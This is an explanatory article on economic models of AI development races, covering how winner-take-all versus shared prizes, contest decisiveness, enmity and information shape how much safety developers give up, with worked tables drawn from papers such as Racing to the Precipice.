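# Winner-take-all and shared prizes in AI development contests: how the reward structure affects risk-taking and the value of safer technology

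## Background: racing for a reward with a technology that can fail

Companies, laboratories and states compete to build the most capable advanced AI system. Testing a system and making it safer takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could use to make it more capable. A developer that tests less can release its system sooner, but the system is more likely to fail badly. How much risk developers accept depends partly on how the reward is split between first place and the rest.

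Two equally able developers compete for a market worth 100. If both test fully, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and, to keep the arithmetic simple, nothing goes wrong. If only one cuts its testing, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, but its system then has an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the market for both. Second place may earn nothing, a third of the market, or half. The table gives average earnings for these invented figures.

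| Second place earns | Both test fully: each earns | One cuts testing: it earns | One cuts testing: its careful rival earns | Both cut testing: each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 42.3 |
| A third | 50 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| Half | 50 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 42.3 |

When second place earns nothing, a developer earns more by cutting testing whatever its rival does. It earns 55.2 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 42.3 instead of 36.8 if the rival also cuts testing. So both cut testing, the chance of disaster reaches about 15 percent, and each developer earns less than if both had tested. When second place earns a third of the market, a developer earns slightly more by testing in both cases. With an equal split, finishing first brings no extra reward, so cutting testing only adds danger.

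Economists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone, as the top row of the table shows. In most models of AI races, researchers find the Nash equilibrium under a given set of rewards and then calculate how much risk it involves.

The comparison behind the table is short. Against a careful rival, cutting pays when

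extra chance of winning × (winner's reward − loser's reward) > added chance of disaster × what the developer stands to lose.

If second place gets nothing, the left side is 0.10 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, so the developer does not test. If second place gets a third of the prize, the left side falls to 3.3 and the right side to 4.3, so the developer tests.

### The safety-performance tradeoff and the shared disaster

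The safety-performance tradeoff is the limit on how capable developers can make a system at each level of safety, given present technology. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned one model of this into an interactive web tool, compares the tradeoff to the one between risk and return in investing.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write the tradeoff as a formula:

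s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, X is the computing power it uses for safety, p is the performance of its system, and A and α are constants. The exponent θ sets how steep the tradeoff between safety and performance is. If θ equals 1, doubling performance while X stays the same halves the odds of safety, so a system with a 90 percent chance of being safe drops to about 82 percent. If θ is zero or negative, raising performance does not reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example, since few people would buy one that performed well but crashed often. They also point out that a developer can change the balance between performance and safety after building the system, for example by letting a self-driving mode operate on city streets as well as on motorways.

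A disaster in these models hurts everyone. In Jensen and colleagues' version, the winner of the contest receives 1 and the losers 0, but after a disaster nobody receives the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Risk-taking therefore has what economists call an external cost, which is harm to people other than the one who decides. The bottom row of the table isolates this cost. A developer that cuts its testing there lowers its own earnings by 4 and its rival's by 4, but considers only its own loss. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes the same effect in a model with any number of developers. With three developers, each considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Losses to the public are additional, and the developers in Gan's model ignore them entirely.

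Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not, because the catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff identically and so cancels out of the decision whether to wait, however large it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. It models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, where a disaster permanently ends the profits of both, and finds that a higher hazard favours slowing down. The effect of the danger depends largely on whether a developer can change the odds by holding back. If it expects the same disaster either way, the danger gives it no reason to hold back. In the example above, the developer's own testing does affect the odds, so the 8 percent weighs against cutting it.

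### What "winner-take-all" runs together

"Winner-take-all" covers three separate features of a contest: how likely the better performer is to win, how much more the winner gets, and whether only the winner's system is used.

**Decisiveness** is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It is high at a village show, where the heaviest pumpkin wins even if the difference is a gram, and lower in a raffle, where someone who buys twice as many tickets as a neighbour is only twice as likely to win. Modellers represent decisiveness with a contest success function, a formula that turns the contestants' performances into each one's chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues use the raffle's formula, each developer's performance divided by the total, so a developer twice as capable as its only rival still loses one time in three. When decisiveness is low enough, a developer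 can be better off testing fully even if second place earns nothing. If cutting tests in the example raised the chance of winning to 52 percent instead of 60, a developer that cut tests alone would earn 47.8 instead of 50.

**Prize spread** is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive if no disaster happens. When two colleagues compete for one manager's post, the spread is the difference between the manager's salary and the salary of the colleague who isn't promoted. In the table, the spread is 100, then 33, then 0. The prize share (π) is the fraction of the industry's total reward that depends on who wins. It ranges from 1 when the winner takes everything to 0 when the reward is split equally, and is one third in the table's middle row.

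**Deployment of the winner alone** means that only the winning developer's system can cause harm. When a city holds a design competition for a bridge, it builds one design, so flaws in the rejected drawings hurt nobody. Competing restaurants all serve food, so any of them can make customers ill. Jensen and colleagues model both cases. If two developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of being safe, the chance of no disaster is 90 percent when only the winner's system is used and 81 percent when both are.

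This apparent benefit also changes what developers choose. The table assumes that both systems go into use. If only the winner's did, a developer that cut its tests and lost would still collect its third of the market without its own bad system ever running. A developer that was the only one to cut tests would then earn 50.1 instead of 49.1, just above the 50 from testing, so both would cut their tests.

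Authors use the one phrase for different features. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls its payoffs strictly winner-takes-all, which is a statement about the prize spread. Gan uses the phrase for the extreme of decisiveness, where the first developer to arrive wins with near certainty, and keeps the prize share as a separate quantity. For a small head start the two have the same effect. With N equally placed developers, arriving one month earlier raises a developer's expected reward by the fraction

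κ · π · (N − 1) / N

where κ is decisiveness per month of lead. Gan's illustrative values are three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which give 2.5 percent a month. Doubling κ and halving π leaves that figure where it was. An observer who sees only how hard developers race therefore cannot tell whether a close contest or a large prize drives them, and Gan has to assume a prize share before fitting κ. For anyone who wants to change the incentive, the distinction matters a good deal, since sharing revenue acts on π and does nothing to κ.

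### Risk compensation

People may take more risk because an activity has become safer, which is called risk compensation. The best-known claim about it concerns cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s the US government made safety features such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual brakes compulsory. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by driving more recklessly. He later described the result, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, as more accidents, each tending to do less harm, with no net change in driver deaths. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the reasoning back to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970.

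Later studies have mostly found that drivers offset less of the benefit of safety devices than Peltzman claimed, and some have detected no offsetting at all. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to be much larger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) looked for offsetting in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would be in more danger if belted drivers took less care. Using US data on belt use from 1983 to 1997, it found fewer deaths among car occupants and no significant change among the other groups. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work", and says that his critics accept the mechanism but dispute its size.

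Evidence from ordinary roads may understate risk compensation in a race, because most drivers gain little from being ahead of the next car, while an AI developer may gain a great deal from leading. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition is not necessary for risk compensation in AI development, but often makes it worse.

The offset fraction measures how much of a safety gain developers give back by pushing speed or capability further:

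offset fraction = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall in risk if behaviour had not changed)

A value of 0 means that developers give back none of the safety gain, 1 means that they give back all of it, and anything above 1 means that the improvement has made the world more dangerous. In Gan's worked example, three racing developers start with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a deliberately high figure taken from a scenario. Safety research then becomes 25 percent more productive, which would lower the risk to 63 percent if the developers kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent, so they give back about a quarter of the gain. For larger improvements in Gan's simulations, the fraction stays between 26 and 34 percent.

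A reward structure can move the offset fraction and the level of risk in opposite directions. This can happen because developers eventually reach a performance ceiling, beyond which giving up more safety adds almost no capability. Suppose reckless developers are already at the ceiling and run a 40 percent risk of disaster. A technique that halves the risk takes them to 20 percent, and they stay there because they have almost nothing to gain from taking more risk. Their offset fraction is 0. Now suppose careful developers are well below the ceiling, at 10 percent risk. The same technique could take them to 5 percent, but it also lets them gain capability with less loss of safety, so they might push on until the risk is back at 9 percent. That would cancel 4 of the 5 percentage points, an offset fraction of 0.8. The careful developers are still much safer, even though the technique lowers their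 risk by only 1 percentage point, compared with 20 for the reckless developers.

A large gap between the prizes for winning and losing tends to push developers towards maximum capability, while a shared prize gives them more reason to hold back. Sharing can therefore lower the risk, but developers who hold back also have more room to use the next safety improvement to increase capability. Whether they do depends on the shape of the tradeoff between safety and capability and on how each prize structure rewards a further lead.

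### Where the models come from

Economists developed most of these models before anyone applied them to AI. From the late 1970s they modelled patent races, in which firms spend on research to reach an invention first. Gan names Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) among the starting points, followed by work in the 1980s on pre-emption and leapfrogging. Parallel research treated promotions and sporting prizes as tournaments, in which the organiser sets the gap between first and second prize to encourage effort. In a simple patent race, the only damage is the loser's wasted research budget.

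From 2013 on, models of AI races added a disaster that the race makes more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the first well-known one, *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it as a race in which each firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to do the same. Later models gave developers different choices. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers can buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms split scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of arriving first, and safety, which slows them down.

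Direct tests are fewer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews laboratory studies in which people often take more risk when a contest is closer to winner-take-all. According to the paper, these studies rarely involve a repeated race in which each risky step both speeds progress and adds to the danger.

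## All-or-nothing races: the best performer wins everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the developer with the best performance is certain to win, however small its lead. The paper began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Several later models extend it or change one of its parts.

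### The rules of the race

1. Each developer has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each developer chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Each developer's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s. The highest score wins the race and builds the first AI.
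4. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect.

A developer with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to one with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5, and the world then faces an 80 percent chance of disaster.

A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a developer receives 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much worse the developer finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, where a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

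Under these payoffs, winning with no precautions is worth nothing, so a developer does not simply maximize its chance of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses this point to explain why competition need not push precautions down to the minimum. If winning would be worthless, a developer would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a better outcome if it does win.

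### The equilibrium between two developers

Suppose two developers know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap of Δ and has chosen safety s. The laggard can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) · s on average. Or it can overtake. Because it is Δ behind in capability, it has to go more than Δ below the leader in safety. It then wins for certain and earns just under s − Δ. Overtaking pays when

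s − Δ > (1 − e) · s, which is the same as s > Δ / e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake, which is the smaller of 1 and Δ / e.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the laggard can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning is then worth just under 0.5 to the laggard, more than the 0.4 it would get from losing, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, the laggard would have to drop to just under 0.3 to win, and it stays behind because losing is already worth 0.3. The table gives the leader's safety level for three gaps, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

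| Capability gap | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The laggard cuts its precautions too, even though it loses. In the example it chooses safety 0.3, which makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose the race if it became any safer. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same two choices by starting from a race with some luck in it and shrinking the luck to nothing. Without luck, when the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, a leader at 0.4 and a laggard at 0.1 would also be stable, although the laggard would regret winning. If luck plays any part in the race, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it approaches 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the laggard as the luck disappears.

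Near-equal developers end up with almost no safety because the laggard can take the lead by cutting safety slightly more than the gap between them. Suppose the gap is 0.01, enmity is 0.5 and both developers start at safety 0.9. The laggard can win by dropping to 0.88, which adds two percentage points of risk. The leader matches the cut and is ahead again. Each further cut adds just as little risk, and the developers stop only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.02. At that point the leader earns 0.02 and the laggard 0.01. If both had stayed at 0.9, they would have earned 0.9 and 0.45.

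### Enmity as a prize spread

If no disaster happens, the winner receives 1 and the loser 1 − e, so the prize spread is e. Winner-take-all is the case e = 1, and anything lower is a shared prize. Since the model fixes the values of victory and disaster at 1 and 0, enmity for any other set of rewards is

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's safe win) ÷ (value of winning − value of a disaster)

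If two developers split a market two to one and would earn nothing after a disaster, their enmity is 0.5. At a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is then 0.6, compared with 0.3 when the winner takes everything. At the same gap, the leader takes full precautions if the runner-up earns at least 70 percent as much as the winner, or about 41 percent of the market.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same property. Developers in its model pledge part of any extremely large profits to good causes, which leaves them a smaller prize to compete for. If they pledge half, enmity halves if they value the causes as highly as their own profits, and falls by less if they value the causes less.

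Sharing the prize reduces risk much less when rivals are close. The smallest lead decides who gets the larger share, so even a small difference in reward is worth a lot of risk. At a gap of 0.01, a two-to-one split lowers the risk of disaster only from 99 to 98 percent, and full safety requires the runner-up to earn at least 99 percent as much as the winner.

Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster is, which enters the bottom half of the formula. If the loser gets nothing, and a disaster is as far below nothing as victory is above it, enmity is 0.5, the same as for the two-to-one split. In this model, low enmity could therefore come from either a greater fear of disaster or a more equal division of the prize.

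### Capability, numbers and information

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities that developers might have. The result depends on μ, the range of capability. At μ = 1, a developer can make up the difference between the weakest and strongest possible developers by dropping all its precautions. At μ = 4, doing so makes up only a quarter of the difference, so capability matters more than risk-taking.

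The answer also depends on what developers know when they choose their safety. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases.

In the no-information case, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper likens this to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would work. With n developers, each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A small cut in safety, ε, raises that chance by ε / μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e. The cut also lowers the developer's payoff by ε in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ / (e · n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

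**Private information.** Each developer knows only its own capability, c, and chooses a safety level of s = c / (e · (n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of developers. With two developers and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. More capable developers choose more safety because they are likely to win without taking risks.

**Public information.** Everyone knows every capability. The leader's safety is the gap to second place divided by enmity, as in the two-developer case.

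The paper plots the resulting risks as curves. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Developers | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
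| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

A larger μ never raises the risk, whatever the other settings. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little to change μ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

More developers usually mean more danger, and total risk rises with their number in Gan's calibrated cases too. With public information, adding developers makes it more likely that the runner-up is close behind the leader. With private information, adding developers can lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two developers to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak developers take risks in that case and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

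The paper's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. The no-information case is never more dangerous than the others, because a developer that cannot tell whether it is just behind a rival has less to gain from a small cut in safety. Public information is more dangerous than private information when μ is large. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if every developer is weak, which becomes very unlikely as the range of capability grows. Under public information, the top two developers only need to be close in capability. With two developers, doubling a large μ cuts the risk to a quarter under private information but only to about half under public information. At low μ and low enmity, private information can be more dangerous than public, as in the third row of the table.

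Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects of information with the cold war. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I in October 1957. It then hurried and put a satellite in orbit four months later. In the missile race, the United States hurried because it lacked information. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that beliefs about a rival change how hard states race, but they provide little evidence about how many precautions either side gave up.

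### Which results depend on which assumption

The assumption that the best score always wins leads near-equal developers to cut safety almost to zero. Once luck plays some part, a tiny cut in safety no longer guarantees a win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, the safety of closely matched developers rises quickly as decisiveness, or how reliably the best score wins, falls. They also find that public information is worse than private information only when decisiveness is high. More enmity still lowers safety in their version of the model.

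**Only the winner's system goes into use.** In the example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard's safety of 0.3 therefore causes no harm. If both systems ran and could fail independently, the same choices would give an 82 percent chance of disaster instead of 40 percent. Developers would also choose differently. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, developers with no information and an enmity of 1 choose half as much safety, unless they were going to take full precautions anyway. Each developer's own precautions then have less effect on the outcome.

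**The model reduces the race to one final event.** Developers choose once, so they cannot respond to each other's restraint or lose business along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead divides the race into many rounds. In each round, two developers share the income from their current products in proportion to their speed. A developer that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing, long before anyone wins the race.

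Repeated choices also make cooperation possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms set their speed at every moment, and at intermediate levels of hazard there is one equilibrium in which they race and another in which both slow down. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact that neither side wants to break, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

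The rule that close races are the most dangerous may not hold after the change either. In the one-shot race, a wider gap never raises the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

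**Developers can choose any level of safety.** Near-equal developers reach zero safety through many small cuts, so the result changes if small cuts are impossible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states competing for superintelligence, allows only two choices. A state either pauses, which is fully safe, or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The preprint also lets the catastrophe be far worse than losing the race.

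In a simplified version with the 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, two equal states choose whether to pause or race. The better score wins for certain, victory is worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races alone is certain to win, but its expected value is 0.85 minus 15 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. Racing alone is worse than pausing once the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If states could instead choose any level of safety, either could win by cutting its precautions slightly. For a catastrophe of any given size, some cut would be small enough to be worth the risk, so a mutual pause would collapse.

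The pause is still fragile because if one state races, the other does better by racing too. Both states pausing and both states racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the result depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues find this pattern in part of their fuller model. In another part, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it hopes to overtake the leader. Both states still race in the model when they are nearly level and catastrophe would not be bad enough to outweigh the fear of being overtaken.

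In all of these variants, precautions still slow a developer down. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that this is always so. Customers may reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. If precautions raised a developer's score, developers would have no reason to cut them, even in a winner-take-all race.

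## Contests decided partly by chance

A developer that is slightly ahead in AI may still lose. Its rival may try a method that happens to work better, or win customers with a weaker product. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out of their model, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Other models give the weaker developer some chance of winning, which shrinks as the leader's advantage grows.

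### Two formulas for a lead

Economists mostly use two contest success functions. If two developers have performances x₁ and x₂, the ratio form gives the first one a chance of winning of

x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m)

and the difference form gives it a chance of

e^(κx₁) / (e^(κx₁) + e^(κx₂))

The formulas are easier to read as odds. In the ratio form, the leader's odds of winning are (x₁ / x₂)^m to 1, so they depend on how many times better the leader is. In the difference form, they are e^(κ(x₁ − x₂)) to 1, so they depend on the size of the gap. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. Both m and κ measure decisiveness. The table shows how much a 10 percent lead helps in the ratio form.

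| m | Leader's odds | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 | 61.7% |
| 50 | 117 to 1 | 99.2% |

At m = 0, the contest is a pure lottery in which performance makes no difference. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race, where the leader always wins, however small the lead. The difference form has the same two limits.

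In the difference form, the value of a 10 percent lead depends on the size of the scores. If κ is 0.1, a developer that scores 11 against 10 wins 52.5 percent of the time, and one that scores 110 against 100 wins 73.1 percent of the time. In the ratio form, both have the same chance. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions* that taking logarithms turns one form into the other. If each doubling of computing power helps a developer equally, whatever the size of its cluster, the ratio form suits effort measured in computing power and the difference form suits effort measured in doublings.

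Both formulas can describe a contest in which each developer's result depends on its performance and on luck, and the best result wins. One particular distribution of luck produces the difference form if luck is added to performance, and another produces the ratio form if luck multiplies it. In both cases, decisiveness is higher when there is less luck. Jia and colleagues also report that Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe linked the ratio form to research. In their model, several firms run experiments, each experiment is equally likely to produce the best design, and the firm with the best design wins. A firm that runs 11 experiments against a rival's 10 therefore has an 11 in 21 chance of winning, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

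### When each form fits

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued for the difference form at a time when economists studying lobbying and similar contests had used the ratio form almost exclusively. His main examples came from war. He expected the ratio form to fit near-ideal conditions, such as a uniform battlefield and full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts in which the losing side can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

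In the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything if its opponent makes even a tiny effort. In the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning the prize or some share of it, since Hirshleifer allows both readings of the formula. Peace, where neither side makes any effort, therefore cannot be an equilibrium in the ratio form, because either side could win the whole prize with the smallest effort. It can hold in the difference form if the prize is small enough or the contest is indecisive enough.

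The two forms also differ in when extra effort raises a side's chance of winning the most. In the difference form, this happens when both sides exert equal effort. Hirshleifer thought this matched military experience, in which going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain. In the ratio form with m above 1, it happens when a side is still exerting less effort than its rival. If m is 3 and the rival's effort is 100, that point is about 79, where the chance of winning is one third. If m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

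Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions lead to each formula. Both formulas assume that the contest between any two sides depends only on those two. The ratio form then follows if all the chances stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, and the difference form follows if they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a family of formulas from mixtures of these last two assumptions.

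A modeller can therefore choose between the forms by asking what happens when all developers improve together. The ratio form fits if doubling every developer's computing power leaves their chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form fits if adding 10 points to every developer's test score does. Which form better describes AI development depends on the market and the technology.

### The slope and the temptation to cut safety

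The extra chance of winning that a developer gets by cutting safety depends on the slope of the contest success function, which is how fast the chance of winning rises as performance improves. In the difference form, a developer whose present chance of winning is p faces a slope of

κ · p · (1 − p)

This is κ/4 when the two sides are evenly matched. It falls to 0.09κ when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to about 0.01κ at 99 percent. The table shows what a developer gains by cutting safety enough to raise its performance by 0.1, when κ is 5.

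| Position before the cut | Chance before | Chance after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ahead | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 ahead | 92.4% | 95.3% | 2.8 |
| Level | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 0.5 behind | 7.6% | 11.9% | 4.3 |
| 1 behind | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.4 |

The same cut in safety is worth more than 40 times as much to a developer that is level with its rival as to one that is a full point ahead. A developer that is far ahead hardly needs the extra performance, and one that is far behind would almost certainly lose anyway. Raising κ makes the contest more decisive. The slope becomes steeper between equals and flatter when the gap is wide, so the temptation to cut safety is more concentrated in close races.

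### A risky race with some luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues add this slope to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with two states competing. Performance is still capability minus safety, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the payoffs are unchanged.

The main change is that the difference form decides who wins. Its decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues write as m, is the κ in the formula above. At κ = 6, luck typically moves the gap between the two states by about 0.3, while a state that dropped every precaution would gain 1.

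They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology is the next version of an existing one. On that view, a contest to train a larger model by a known method would be more decisive than a contest to find a new method.

If two developers know that they are equally capable, the equilibrium is easy to find. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a developer's chance of winning by κε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level, s, times enmity. The cut also costs ε in the half of cases in which the developer would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

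s = 2 / (κ × enmity)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. In a winner-take-all contest, where enmity is 1, equal developers therefore take full precautions as long as κ is 2 or less. At κ = 10 their safety level is 0.2, and it approaches zero only as victory becomes certain.

Luck also makes sharing the prize more useful in a close race. When the best performer always wins, two equal developers drop all their precautions unless the prize is split exactly equally. When luck plays a part and κ = 10, a two-to-one split of the market halves enmity and lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Halving κ instead would lower the risk by the same amount, because κ and enmity affect it only through their product, as do κ and the prize share in Gan's formula.

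No formula this simple exists for unequal developers, but the risks can be computed numerically by balancing the same gains and losses. The table shows the results for a winner-take-all contest.

| κ | Chance of disaster, equal developers | Chance of disaster, capability gap of 0.3 | Leader's chance of winning with that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 58% |
| 5 | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| 10 | 80% | 71% | 71% |
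| 20 | 90% | 76% | 82% |
| 50 | 96% | 75% | 93% |
| No limit (certain victory) | 100% | 70% | 100% |

When the developers are equal and κ is above 2, making the contest more decisive always increases the risk. With a gap of 0.3, the risk rises steeply, peaks, and then falls slightly as the contest becomes more decisive. If the better performer is certain to win, the leader can stop cutting safety as soon as its performance matches the laggard's. If luck still plays a part, matching the laggard would give the leader only an even chance of winning, so it gives up more safety to stay further ahead.

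The top row shows that a close race is not necessarily more dangerous than an uneven one. At κ = 2, equal developers both take full precautions. With a gap of 0.3, the laggard lowers its safety level to 0.86 to make up some of the difference, and it still wins 42 percent of the time.

### What the developers know

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three information conditions as Armstrong and colleagues: states know nobody's capability (no information), only their own (private information), or both (public information). They prove that risk rises with decisiveness under no information and private information, except where the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that the race is more dangerous when victory is certain than when the contest is a pure lottery, not how risk changes in between. In their simulations, risk under public information rises sharply with κ up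 to about 20, then falls slightly.

They plot all three conditions for an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range, μ, of 1.44. The race with no information is never more dangerous than the one with private information. At the plotted values, their formula gives no risk until κ reaches about 4.8, then 5 percent at κ = 6 and 20 percent when victory is certain.

Of the other two conditions, public information is safer than private information below about κ = 6 and more dangerous above it. Luck has two opposite effects on safety. It lets weaker states win more often, and in the private condition these states take the most risk. It also makes cutting safety less rewarding, so every state becomes more careful.

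The second effect is stronger under public information, where most of the danger comes from states that know they are close. They are near the steepest part of the curve, so the slope they face falls quickly as κ falls. Under private information, the winner and the loser are usually further apart, on a flatter part of the curve, so their incentives change more slowly. This explanation works if the slope is the rate at which a state's chance of winning changes with its performance. The paper instead describes it as the rate of change with decisiveness, which cannot be right for equally matched states, because each wins half the time at any κ.

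Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from this that openness about capabilities helps early in a technology's development and can do harm in the final stages. This advice is hard to apply because they do not estimate κ for any real race, and the switch at 6 is for one combination of enmity and μ. At those values, public and private information are also equally dangerous when victory is certain, at just under 50 percent, so in their figure openness does harm only in contests that are decisive but still involve some luck.

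### The Manhattan Project as an illustration

Because decisiveness is hard to measure, Emery-Xu and colleagues look at how much certainty people expressed about a technology. Their example is the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much an extra year of work would achieve, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results on nuclear fission.

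By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast how long its bombs would take to build. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose steeply, reaching 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained when the United States went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this history as a race that became less safe because it became more decisive.

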